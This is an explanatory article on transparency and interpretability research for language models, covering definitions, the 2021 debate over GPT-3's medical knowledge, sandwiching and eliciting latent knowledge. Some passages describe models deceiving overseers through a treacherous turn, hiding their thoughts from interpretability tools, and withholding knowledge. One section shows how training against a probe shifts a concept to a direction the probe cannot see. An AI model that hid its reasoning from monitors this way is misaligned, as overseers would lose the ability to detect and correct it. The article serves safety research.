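# Transparency and interpretability as goals for understanding language models

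## What "transparent" and "interpretable" mean

Transparency and interpretability are overlapping goals of research on artificial intelligence (AI). Both concern whether people can find out what an AI system has learned and why it gives one answer rather than another. Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand a model's internal workings, and also the name of the research field that builds tools for this. Transparency is a looser term that researchers apply to a model whose knowledge and reasoning are open to people, by whatever means, while in law it means disclosure by the developer. The two goals became pressing with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because the rules such a model uses to answer a question come from training rather than from engineers, and nobody writes them down.

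### What a language model computes

A language model calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. These pieces, called tokens, include short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. The model first replaces each token of the input with a list of numbers, then changes those lists in a series of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, then does further arithmetic on the result. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again for the next token.

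In simplified form, the round of arithmetic turns a token's list *h* into

*h* + W₂ · f(W₁ · *h*)

where f replaces negative numbers with zero. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, the numbers that training fixes. The list *h* and everything computed from it are activations, the numbers that the model computes while handling a given text. The weights stay the same whether somebody asks about aspirin or about Aristotle. The activations do not.

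A person who holds the weights can print every number and repeat the calculation exactly, and will still not understand the model. One reason is size. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers document their models and data, lists GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, at 175 billion weights, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 of 2025 at one trillion. GPT-3 uses each weight about once per token, so someone who did one multiplication a second without stopping would need roughly 5,500 years to work out a single token by hand. The other reason is that the weights have no labels, and a single weight, such as 0.0137 in the fortieth layer, is not about aspirin or anything else a reader could name.

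Any meaning in the activations lies in patterns across many numbers. Researchers use the word "feature" for a pattern that represents something, such as a place or a topic. Many features seem to be directions. If the activations are treated as a point *h* in a space with thousands of dimensions, a feature is present to the extent that *h* lies far along a certain line. To look for a feature, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. For example, to look for a feature for truth, the researcher runs a few thousand true and false statements through the model, saves the activations, and fits a list of numbers *w* and a constant *b* so that *w* · *h* + *b* is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations contain information about whether a statement is true. *Beyond the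 Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), describes probes that do this for truth across many topics, as well as directions that researchers have found for location and time.

A successful probe shows that a classifier can read information off the activations, but not how the model computed it or whether the model uses it when it answers. Looking for the units with the strongest activations can also mislead. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that a network can pack unrelated features into overlapping directions, so that one unit serves several functions. They prefer tests that interfere with the computation. A researcher who thinks a circuit (a set of connected features or neurons that together carry out a step) produces a behaviour can swap in activations from other texts and check whether the behaviour survives as the hypothesis predicts.

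### Lipton's division

By 2016, many machine learning papers were calling models interpretable without defining the term. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas, and began by asking why people want interpretations. Models are usually scored by comparing their predictions with the right answers, so people who also ask for an interpretation must care about something the score leaves out. For example, one model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk. This was correct on the data, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withheld the treatment that had lowered their risk.

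Lipton then divided interpretability into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanations, which convey something useful about a trained model, often without revealing how it works. In this scheme, transparency is one kind of interpretability. Other writers treat interpretability as a kind of transparency, and alignment researchers were still arguing over the terms in a 2021 exchange about GPT-3's medical knowledge. Lipton distinguished three notions of transparency.

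*Simulatability* applies to the model as a whole. A person should be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. GPT-3 fails this test because the calculations would take a person several thousand years, but Lipton was making a point about models usually considered interpretable. A long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision tree also takes too long to work through, and a small neural network may be easier to follow.

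*Decomposability* means that each part of a model (each input, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive explanation. For example, a branch of a decision tree might stand for patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. Such explanations can also mislead. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity, since the people most at risk are often the ones who get vaccinated.

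*Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution for linear models, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

A model can satisfy one of the first two notions without the other. *Interpretability in ML*, an overview on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes a decision tree trained to recognise handwritten digits from the brightness of 784 pixels, using only three levels of yes-or-no splits. Anyone can follow such a tree in a few seconds. It was right half the time, much more often than a tree of the same size built on properties that people can name, such as the number of corners. But nobody can tell from looking at it why training produced splits on those pixels.

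Later writers have kept the three terms but changed their meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a long review, arranges them as nested levels, so that any model a person can simulate is also decomposable. The pixel tree is hard to reconcile with this arrangement. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses "algorithmic transparency" to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny, whereas the term previously concerned training. Any language model with published weights arguably meets this condition, but a reader learns almost nothing about the model from knowing that it does.

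Post-hoc explanations include verbal justifications, pictures that highlight the important part of an image, and similar past cases. People also explain their own decisions this way, and others find the explanations useful even though brains are as opaque as any network. The weakness of these explanations is that they may not be faithful, meaning that they may not match the computation that produced the behaviour. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that an "explanation" is usually a second model, built to copy most of what the first one does. The explanation is wrong wherever the two models differ. Language models can also write explanations of their own behaviour. A model that was consistently inclined to tell people what it knows and why it acts would be frank, which is different from being readable with a tool.

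### Usage in 2026

Ten years after Lipton's paper, the vocabulary is still unsettled, as three surveys published within a few months of one another show. Hohensinner and colleagues define interpretability as "a passive property of a model", the extent to which people can understand its insides without auxiliary tools, and explainability as an active process that produces reasons. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, use interpretability for *how* language models operate in general and explainability for *why* a model produced a particular output. In a later chapter of their survey, however, Hohensinner and colleagues use interpretability for whether users can understand why a model gave a certain output, which Ziems and colleagues call explainability.

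Gan and colleagues approach transparency mainly through interpretability methods, which they sort into three kinds. Global methods describe what a model has learned overall, local methods trace one prediction to parts of its input, and mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the computation a network performs. Under the "passive property" definition, mechanistic interpretability would hardly count as interpretability, because it consists almost entirely of auxiliary tools. Definitions of transparency differ too. Hohensinner and colleagues call a model transparent if the developer has published its architecture and weights, but Gan and colleagues also require that people be able to understand what they inspect, and publishing 175 billion weights does not make a model understandable.

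The Alignment Forum once avoided distinguishing the two terms by using a joint tag, "Transparency/Interpretability", which it defined as the ability of people or other outside observers to understand the decision processes and inner workings of AI systems. This is a sensible way to file posts, but it does not help a reader tell whether a laboratory that reports progress on transparency has found a circuit, trained a more candid model or released a document.

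### Disclosure by the developer

Rudin calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Legal transparency requirements mostly address secrecy. Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that their operation is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately, and to supply clear instructions for use. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a bank. On a plain reading, a good manual would meet much of this duty, even if nobody knows how the network arrives at its output. The article does not apply yet because amendments that the European Union published in July 2026 postponed it, along with most other duties for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act Amendments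 Enter into Force*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws already cover.

Disclosure is easier to measure than understanding. The most recent edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they make public about their models, data and practices. The mean score was 41, down 17 points from the year before, though part of the fall may be because several indicators became stricter. IBM scored 95, the highest result in the three years of the index, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored only 32 and 26, even though both publish their models' weights. An outside researcher can therefore train probes on a DeepSeek model and still find little public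 information about its training data. A company could also, in principle, score 100 for a model whose reasoning nobody understands.

### Three routes to a transparent model

The alignment literature has a more practical scheme, based on what developers can do. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, devised it, and *Transparency Trichotomy*, a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, developed it further. Developers can examine a model after training (inspection), reward it during training for being understandable (training), or design it to be readable from the start (architecture). The post compares these routes on scalability (how well a method handles larger models and more data), gameability (how much of its value it loses once something optimises against it), and quality (the level and type of understanding it gives).

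Inspection has depended on human labour. The post's example is a study of the first layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, in which researchers judged 28 of the 64 features to be Gabor filters, which respond to stripes at a particular angle. Judging features one by one scales badly unless somebody automates it. It is also about as easy to fool as the people doing it, which matters most if a model has learned to behave well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. The post treated how much inspection can reveal as an open empirical question.

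In the training route, developers add a term to the quantity that training minimises, roughly

total loss = task loss + λ × (a measure of how opaque the model is)

where λ sets how much the second term counts. This scales well, provided that the measure is cheap to compute. Its danger is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop measuring what it should once people or programs optimise for it. Training will find models that score well, and a model can score well without being any easier to understand. The post cites tree regularisation, a technique that pushes a neural network towards behaviour that a small decision tree can imitate, as an attempt that did not make networks more interpretable. Quality suffers as well, because a measure simple enough to write as a differentiable function will probably capture only simple properties.

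*A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) illustrates the danger with a tool that shows that a model cares about gold coins. If developers train the model until the tool no longer shows this, either the model has stopped caring about gold coins or it has changed in a way that the tool misses. Hubinger calls a tool robust to training if it can still distinguish these cases after developers have trained the model against it. In 2022, he thought there had been essentially no progress towards such a tool.

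Nobody has to interpret a model that is readable by design, so architecture looks like the cleanest route to transparency. But a design that is readable when small may not stay readable as it grows. A person can interpret a decision tree with five variables, whereas one with 5 million is daunting. Labeling a model's components does not help much either. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero has a component called the "value net", but nothing in its training guarantees that this network computes only the value of a position. *Transparency Trichotomy* adds that the best-performing model within a given architecture has to be readable, because people will use that one, and it may be much less readable than the average one.

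The post's 2021 claim that no transparent architecture competed with ordinary networks now looks dated. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models built to be readable, argues that a model can be interpretable and still perform well. It describes several families of design, including sparse models, which keep only a small part of the network active. Developers can also combine approaches, for example by training a network to form separate clusters that people can then inspect one at a time.

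### The objection about "understanding"

A commenter on *Transparency Trichotomy* argued that its scheme does not address the main difficulty, which is that nobody can yet say what "understanding a model" means precisely enough to optimise for it with confidence. The commenter saw this as a single problem shared by all three approaches. Researchers who inspect a network can recognise a filter for stripes, but would probably not notice if those filters were wired together into a search algorithm. Developers who train for understandability do not know which measure would rule out bad behaviour, and those who design for it do not know which properties of a design matter.

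The author largely agreed, and conceded that the post made about zero progress on the hard problem of transparency, but defended the narrower claim that how a developer plans to get from a theory of understanding to an understandable model affects which kind of understanding is worth looking for. For instance, a computer must be able to calculate a training measure millions of times, while an inspector can rely on a judgement that nobody has formalised.

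The objection still mostly holds. *Understanding Large Language Models* (July 2026) argues that existing methods give only partial explanations, and only of processes simpler than the high-level abilities people most want explained, although it also calls mechanistic interpretability indispensable. Asking narrower questions than whether we understand a model has helped somewhat. Hubinger separates best-case transparency, in which a researcher picks one component and works out what it does, from worst-case transparency, in which the researcher checks whether a certain property exists anywhere in the model. Whether a model contains a particular piece of knowledge is a definite question even if "understanding" has no definition. Safety usually requires worst-case transparency, but most tools up to 2022 provided the best-case kind. The distinction does not resolve the commenter's example, though,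 because someone looking for a search algorithm must still be able to recognise one.

### Five questions

Without an agreed definition, the practical course is to put the same questions to every system that somebody describes as transparent.

1. *What becomes visible?* It may be the weights, a feature, a circuit, a written account of the model's reasoning or a company's documents, and none of these can stand in for another.
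2. *To whom?* An interpretability researcher can use a diagram of a circuit. A doctor who has to decide whether to follow the model's advice probably cannot.
3. *Does a tool do the telling, or does the model?* A tool can misread a model that hides nothing, and a model that gives its own account may leave things out.
4. *How does anyone check that the account is true?* An explanation can be plausible and unfaithful at once. Better evidence comes from interventions, or from cases in which the researchers already know the answer.
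5. *What happens to non-human concepts?* These are regularities that a model uses and for which people have no word or idea. The pixel tree has something like them on a very small scale, in splits that work well and correspond to nothing anyone would think to name. A method that describes a model only in existing human terms has to drop such concepts or force them into the nearest familiar word, unless people can learn them.

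## The 2021 exchange about GPT-3's medical knowledge

In early March 2021, a handful of AI safety researchers debated how to get good health advice out of GPT-3. They did so in the comments on a draft of *The Case for Aligning Narrowly Superhuman Models* by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Most of the comments came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI (2021) wrote that the conversation touched on some of its staff's more important views on alignment. The participants all wanted to find out what language models know, but they disagreed about whether "transparency" was a good name for that aim and whether achieving it required looking inside a model.

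### A model that may know more than its supervisors

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on an enormous amount of text about symptoms and remedies, so Cotra suspected that the model could give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would. It did not do so reliably, because it had learned to continue text, and a plausible continuation of a question about a rash is whatever a random internet user might reply, which Cotra compared to a strange improv game. She called a model *narrowly superhuman* if it was better than some group of people at some task, or could be with the right training.

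The difficulty lies in the training signal. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero plays Go far better than the people who built it, but the rules of Go determine who has won, so training can keep rewarding better play. No such rules determine which health advice is right. Developers usually rely on human ratings instead, and these fail where the model has information that the rater lacks. Suppose a patient's tiredness and tingling feet come from a lack of vitamin B12, but the rater suspects stress. If the rater prefers the answer about stress, training will make the model more likely to give that answer, whatever information about B12 its weights contain.

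Cotra's draft asked how to train GPT-3 to give "the best health advice it can give" using demonstrations or feedback from people who in some sense understand less about illness than it does. After Yudkowsky's first comment, she removed the reference to demonstrations and feedback and also asked how anyone could tell that the model was doing the best it could.

### Sandwiching

To test answers to these questions, Cotra proposed a kind of experiment she called sandwiching, because the model's capability falls between those of two groups of people. For health advice, the less capable group might be casual online workers and the more capable group doctors.

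1. Researchers choose a task without a clear scorekeeper, at which the model could do better than the online workers but not better than the doctors.
2. The online workers train the model, with any help the researchers can devise. For example, other models might help them check answers, or might debate the answers in front of them.
3. The doctors, and any data from them, stay out of the training.
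4. At the end, the doctors judge whether the model's advice is as good as it would have been if they had trained it themselves.

If it is, the method has drawn out something that the online workers could not have supplied or even recognised on their own. Cotra hoped that a method that worked for several tasks and for people of different skill levels would keep working once models surpassed the best experts and nobody could carry out the last step.

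The closest existing work was *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), in which Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used people's judgements of a model's summaries to train it to summarise Reddit posts. That was an easier case because the people giving feedback could read the post and tell which summary was better.

Two readers of the published version had opposite worries. One thought the problem would be hard to solve, since businesses have faced it for centuries. A business owner who knows roughly what a contract should achieve, working with a lawyer, still usually produces a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in the law. The other feared that the problem would be too easy, because developers could fine-tune GPT-3 (train it further) on a collection of expert medical advice. The ban on expert data rules this out, since training on doctors' advice would show only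 that the model can learn from doctors.

Yudkowsky thought that sandwiching was a different project from getting GPT-3 to "cough up" what it knows about health, and in some ways a more ambitious one. He thought it could help researchers study how a clever system that searches for persuasive answers may find ones that fool people. They could test this with people who are easy to fool, while others who are harder to fool check the result. But he objected to the assumption that a method that worked in these experiments would keep working once models surpassed the people checking them. The experiment might have succeeded only because the system could not yet model human psychology in detail, because training had applied little pressure, or because the test questions resembled the training questions. He wanted researchers to list such conditions, since all of them could fail to hold for a much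 more capable system.

### Why Yudkowsky, Hubinger and Cotra wanted to know what GPT-3 knew

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that the draft treated GPT-3 as a black box. He wrote that the model contained a great deal of medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it in preference to other patterns it had stored. People could only word their requests so that a good answer was also the most likely next text, which took a lot of work and still left a risk that the model would imitate an internet troll. He was more hopeful about approaches that tried to find the knowledge inside the model and get the model to use it than about new ways to influence the model from outside. He expected that a system with superhuman ability would kill everyone if it were as opaque as GPT-3.

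Yudkowsky argued that improving answers from outside, task by task, leaves people just as ignorant of what the system is thinking, and that this ignorance is what becomes dangerous. He did not claim that outside pressure could never improve health advice, and he praised the summarisation work for finding an efficient way to apply it. He also did not want Cotra to prescribe a method. He estimated that 19 out of 20 bright ideas in machine learning do not work especially well, so he thought a call for research should state the problem precisely and leave the solution open.

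Hubinger agreed, and called language model transparency the most valuable direction within standard machine learning research. He also preferred work on getting GPT-3 to answer truthfully over work on getting it to give useful medical advice, because a useful product needs a lot of engineering unrelated to alignment. He ultimately wanted a model that tells people everything it knows, a property that the researcher Paul Christiano had studied as "ascription universality".

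Cotra replied that a project to make GPT-3 honest would probably attract dull work on errors that people can already spot. She wanted researchers to work on topics where the model could add to what people know. Hubinger had not considered this, and it made him more favourable to her proposal, though he still worried that it would lead to a lot of useless product engineering.

She had a similar reservation about the word "transparency". She shared the aim, but to her the word suggested tools that do a kind of neuroscience on networks, like those of Chris Olah, a researcher known for working out what individual neurons in image classifiers respond to. She doubted that such tools would scale to cases where people lack the concepts the model uses. A researcher can label a neuron "fur" because they know what fur is. But if a model predicts a drug's side effects from a regularity that no doctor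 has noticed, the researcher may see the neuron activate and still not know how to label it.

This is a serious objection to reading a model with tools, but it also applies to asking the model. An honest model would still have to explain the regularity in words that people understand, and those words may not exist. It could tell a patient to stop taking the drug, which is all that good health advice requires, but the patient would have to trust it without knowing the reason. Cotra's proposal partly allows for this. Its standard is whether people can get good advice and have grounds for trusting it, which is less demanding than understanding how the model reached it.

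Yudkowsky supported Olah's interpretability research. When Cotra wrote in a draft that MIRI considered almost all outside research nearly useless, he replied that every year or two he checked whether Olah had all the resources he could use, and that he wished it were possible to spend a billion dollars on that research.

### The argument over names

Since "transparency" had the wrong associations, the commenters looked for another word. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, said that he and a colleague used "understandability" to avoid sounding as if they meant ordinary transparency work in machine learning. The word emphasizes whether a person ends up understanding the model. Yudkowsky offered "clarity", "legibility" and "cognitive readability". Clarity and legibility could describe a model whose parts are easy to make out, even if nobody has read them yet. Cognitive readability is more specific,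 because it means that a person should be able to read the model's thinking, not only its architecture or outputs.

Cotra adopted none of them, saying she had not found a name she believed in and wanted to publish. In a footnote to her post, she described the idea as working out "what models are thinking and why", especially on subjects where people know less than the model. She said she was unsure what this would look like in practice, but it might mean work like Olah's or training models to answer questions about their own thinking.

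After the comments appeared online, a reader argued that all the suggested names wrongly bring to mind a person examining a piece of silicon with a magnifying glass and reading off what goes on inside. Cotra wanted to ask GPT-3 to apply its medical knowledge, have it comply, and know that it had complied. The reader thought tools for looking inside were probably a step towards this, especially towards knowing that it had complied, but that the goal was closer to GPT-3 being frank. Another participant liked "frankness" and added "forthrightness" and "openness".

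The change to "frankness" means the model has to do work that the investigator would otherwise do. A colleague can read a doctor's good records without the doctor's help, but a frank doctor also tells the colleague what the records leave out. It is hard to judge from what a doctor says whether the doctor is being frank, and the same is true of a model. Frankness is what a user would want from a medical adviser, but it does not provide the third part of the reader's own description, which was knowing that the model has complied.

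### Passive and active transparency

Another comment in the same thread predicted "a massive and important distinction" between passive and active transparency. The commenter expected active transparency to be much shakier and thought it might conceal something fatal. They thought it unfortunate that passive transparency was the cruder technology at the time, because it has far fewer ways to go wrong. The comment did not define either term, and readers can take them in two ways.

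On one reading, transparency is passive if people examine a model that does nothing to help them, and active if the model reports on itself. This reading fits the thread, in which the preceding comments were about frankness. It also explains the warning, since a model that reports on itself can lie, and fits the remark about crude technology, because in 2021 researchers could read very little of a language model with the tools they had.

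Hubinger interpreted the terms differently in his reply. He guessed that inspection and training, two of his three routes to a transparent model, would mostly count as active, and that the third, architecture, would mostly count as passive. The difference here is whether transparency depends on how training goes. If every model that an architecture allows is readable, it does not matter which one training produces. With the other two routes, developers have to argue that training moves in small enough steps for them to follow how the model is changing, and that they would notice a change for the worse before the model could hide it. Hubinger accepted that safety would need an argument of this kind, though he would have preferred not to need one.

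The two readings differ on the most common case, training a probe on a finished model, which is passive work under the first reading and active work under the second. The first reading seems closer to what the commenter meant, but nobody in the thread settled the matter, so a writer who uses either term has to say which sense they mean.

### Selecting models that look good to the tools

The participants also discussed whether transparency tools could warn of a treacherous turn, which Cotra's draft had considered. In this scenario, a model behaves well during training because it is aware of being trained, then causes harm once it is free to. Yudkowsky thought that some idea of what the system was thinking would at least provide a couple of warning lights. These would fail once the system was smart enough to hide both its thoughts and its intention to hide them from the tools. He expected this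 to take more ability than fooling people through behaviour alone, so the tools would keep working for longer and give better warning than observing the system's behaviour. But he also expected that people in a race might ignore the warnings.

Hubinger wanted transparency tools to show developers what is happening during training early enough for them to change course before a deceptive model exists. He wrote that "we've already lost" if a model is actively trying to trick the tools, so he did not plan to use them to catch one.

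Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued that if whoever gives the feedback can see how the model reasons, training can select models that reach the right answer for the right reason. He hoped this would select heavily against treachery. Cotra worried that selecting models that look good when examined with the available tools might produce models that only look good, so she preferred to keep the tools out of the training signal. Hubinger agreed that keeping them out would be ideal, but thought the risk very manageable. He expected that a good overseer could mostly avoid being misled by the training procedure, because it is simple and adjusts weights in small steps without planning, whereas an overseer facing a deceptive model would probably lose.

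However, training can defeat an interpretability tool even though it plans nothing. *The Story So Far*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the simplest way to use interpretability in training, which is to find a concept in the model and penalise the model whenever it uses that concept. Penalising the concept of race should produce a model that makes race-blind hiring decisions, and penalising dishonesty should produce one that cannot consider lying. But training still rewards the model for doing its tasks well, and the concept helps with those tasks.

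The arithmetic shows what happens next. Suppose that a probe detects the concept by how far the activations *h* lie along a direction *w*. Training then minimises

task loss + λ × (*w* · *h*)²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Removing the concept brings the second term to zero but makes the first term worse. Moving the concept to another direction *v*, at right angles to *w*, also brings the second term to zero, since *w* · *v* = 0, and costs nothing on the task. In a space with thousands of dimensions, there are thousands of directions at right angles to *w*. The later layers have to learn to read the concept from its new place, but ordinary training can teach them that. The probe then reports that the concept has gone. Researchers can train a new probe to find *v*, but if they add it to the penalty, they start the same process again.

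This supports Cotra's caution, at least for simple probes. Hubinger's confidence in 2021 is also hard to reconcile with his assessment a year later, when he saw essentially no progress towards a tool that stays reliable after developers train against it. The question is still open. One reader, commenting on a 2025 essay by Hubinger, singled out making probes more robust and then training against them as a particularly exciting direction.

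Developers also have an option between Shah's proposal and Cotra's: they can keep the tool's output out of the loss and use it only to decide whether to change the training data or start again. This still selects for models that pass, but a few dozen human decisions exert far less selection pressure than millions of automatic updates.

### Whether the knowledge was there to extract

The exchange rested on the assumption that GPT-3 had medical knowledge it was not using, but one reader of Cotra's post pointed out that this might be false. GPT-3 might combine something like a model of the truth with a model of people's mistakes. It would first represent the patient's probable illness and then work out what a confused forum user would say about it. In that case, there would be knowledge to extract. Or it might contain a jumble of possible statements, with nothing that separates good advice from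 nonsense. Then nobody could find the truth by looking inside the model, developers would have to supply a filter from outside, and Cotra's project would be "basically doomed". The reader thought the answer lay at some unknown point between these extremes.

Another reader suggested that a model could contain useful knowledge without any general sense of what is true. Suppose the side effects of a drug depend on 15 facts about a patient, through a function that a small network with 5,000 parameters could compute. GPT-3 might learn that function from thousands of Reddit posts about the drug, because the function helps predict what people write next, even though medical researchers had never worked it out. GPT-3 would then be strongly superhuman at one medical task and unremarkable at conversation.

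The first reader doubted that extracting such a function would count as alignment. If a model knows something but doesn't say it because it isn't trying to help, getting it to say it is alignment work. But if researchers run the model many times and infer facts about a drug from the statistics of its output, they are using it as a data set. Yudkowsky's demand to find the knowledge and have the model apply it makes most sense if the knowledge has a distinct location in the model.

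The first reader also described a procedure that would probably draw out some knowledge whichever picture was right. Researchers would collect human judgements of whether GPT-3's answers were smart and helpful, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions to train GPT-3 further. They would need only GPT-3's outputs and would not examine its internals. Stiennon and colleagues had already used essentially this procedure for summaries, and OpenAI later did so for ChatGPT, released in November 2022.

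### What happened to health advice

Models trained in this way became much better medical advisers. In May 2025, OpenAI published HealthBench, a test made from 5,000 conversations about health. Working with 262 doctors, the company drew up criteria for a good reply to each conversation, with points for things a reply should do and negative points for things it should not. A grading model decides which criteria the reply meets, and the score is

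(sum of points for the criteria met) / (sum of all positive points)

For example, if the criteria for one conversation are worth 10, 5 and −8 points, a reply that meets only the first and last scores 2/15, or 13%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a close descendant of GPT-3, scored 16% overall. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 32%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 60%. On a harder subset, o3 scored 32%, and GPT-5 scored 46% in August 2025.

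No published work shows that OpenAI improved its models' health answers by locating medical knowledge in the network. Shaping the models from outside, without that understanding, was enough for large practical gains. Useful health advice therefore did not have to wait for transparency, contrary to what a reader might have concluded from the 2021 comments. It also looks less likely that truth and error are too mixed in the models to separate. But the models also changed in size, training data and the amount of reasoning they do before answering, so the rise in scores combines new knowledge with better use of old knowledge, and no one can tell how much each contributed.

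HealthBench provides much less evidence about Cotra's second question, whether a model is doing the best it can, because doctors' judgement defines the criteria. A model that had inferred a side effect unknown to doctors would get no credit for mentioning it and might lose points, but could get full marks by leaving it out. HealthBench is also not a sandwiching experiment, because expert judgement sets the standard from the start and developers are free to train on expert data.

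In the part of the study that bears on supervision, OpenAI gave doctors replies written by models and asked them to write better ones. The doctors could improve on the replies of models from September 2024 but not, on average, on those of models from April 2025. So for single written replies, the experts meant to do the final check in a sandwiching experiment were already running out of things to correct.

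Progress on the general problem has been slower. *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from a team that spent a good part of 2025 on supervising difficult tasks with no clear way to score the results, reports little progress. The team does not really know why, but its best guess is that reasoning does not help on the tasks for which it has reliable labels. The essay also warns that once people can no longer follow what models do, training would be like improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. Yudkowsky's argument was about the period after that point, but better health advice is evidence about the period before it.

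### What Hubinger and Yudkowsky said later

Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, returned to these questions in November 2025 with *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He considered most current language models pretty well aligned, and thought that people could still supervise them by reading what they produce. He worried that this would stop working, and listed interpretability first among the remedies. He argued that a more capable model can be better at acting aligned during a test, but it is not clear that it can be better at not thinking about the test while it acts. Researchers may therefore still be able to read the model's internal state after its behaviour stops being informative. As in 2021, he wanted to use interpretability tools mainly during training, to notice when it goes wrong. He also wanted researchers to build models with deliberate flaws that only interpretability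 can detect, and to practise fixing them.

The same list includes "introspective honesty". Models often do not reveal important facts about their goals, intentions and knowledge, and Hubinger expected this to get worse. Many researchers hope that a model's written reasoning will reveal these facts, but he thought this could work in general only by accident. He thought developers should train models to report their intentions and knowledge honestly. So he had kept both of his aims from 2021, which were tools that read the model and a model that tells people what it knows. Each could help check the other, provided developers do not train the model's reports and the tools' readings to agree, because that would bring back the problem Cotra raised.

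Yudkowsky turned his doubts into a forecasting question on Manifold, a prediction site that uses play money: *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern …?* The pattern must come from inside a large language model, and its meaning must be something that AI and cognitive science did not know in 2006. He chose that year as an arbitrary marker for the time before deep learning, and he will judge whether the criteria are met.

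Yudkowsky's example of what does not count is an experiment in which researchers found where the model GPT-J stored the location of the Eiffel Tower and edited it so that the model placed the tower in Rome. Programmers decades earlier could have written the same fact as in(Eiffel-Tower, Rome). The edited model could also give directions to the tower from Berlin, but the experiment did not show how. Finding spatial coordinates inside a model would not count either, so the directions inside models that represent location, which researchers have since found with probes, fall short of his standard. He reasoned that old AI programs had facts and coordinates but could not hold a realistic conversation or invent a good joke. Something else must let language models do so, and he wants someone to find it. In May 2026, traders put the chance at 26%, which partly reflects their guesses about how strictly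 he will judge.

Yudkowsky's standard turns Cotra's doubt that tools would help when people lack the model's concepts into a test, which is whether tools have ever revealed even one such concept. Recent optimism about interpretability mostly doesn't address that question. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. It attributes much of the earlier confusion to weak tools and to design faults in InceptionV1, the image classifier that the field studied first. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in that model's last layer. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If Cammarata is right, inspection is a far less crude technology than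 it seemed in 2021. But people call a neuron easy to interpret when they recognise what it responds to, and Yudkowsky is asking for a pattern that nobody in 2006 would have recognised.

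## The diamond in the vault: getting a model to report what it knows

Cotra's question about GPT-3 and health advice assumed that a model can have information it does not pass on. She returned to the subject in December 2021 in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written with Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation that works on the theory of alignment. They asked how to train a model to report its latent knowledge, which is information it uses internally but does not state, whatever form that knowledge takes inside it. Their report is the most exact statement of transparency as frankness. They wanted to ask a model a plain question about the world and get the best answer it had, without needing to understand how it works.

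### Ascription universality

Christiano had already tried to define when an overseer knows everything a model knows. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he compared a question-answering system A, such as a person with AI assistants, with a computation C, such as a neural network. Roughly, A is universal with respect to C if A knows everything that C can be said to know.

An observer can find out what A believes by asking it. C may not answer questions, so the observer has to infer its beliefs from its behavior, which can be done in several ways. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113327, and would have output 0 had that number been composite, an observer might say that the program knows 113327 is prime. It is harder to say what a chess program believes. An observer will infer beliefs about the position if they assume the program is trying to win, or beliefs about people if they assume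 it is trying to play like a person. Christiano required A to be at least as well informed as C under every reasonable interpretation, rather than choosing one.

He defined "better informed" from the point of view of a judge. Write E_A for A's expectations, E_C for the expectations that some reading gives to C, and E_J for the judge's own. A's beliefs dominate C's if, for every bounded quantity X and every simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

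E_J[X | Φ(E_A, E_C)] = E_J[E_A[X] | Φ(E_A, E_C)]

In words, the judge keeps trusting A about X whatever else the judge learns about the two sets of beliefs. Suppose A puts the chance of a drug's side effect at 20%, while one reading of the network puts it at 60%. The judge should still put it at 20%, because A has already taken into account all the information the network had. The definition depends on who is judging, and Christiano hoped to replace it with one that did not.

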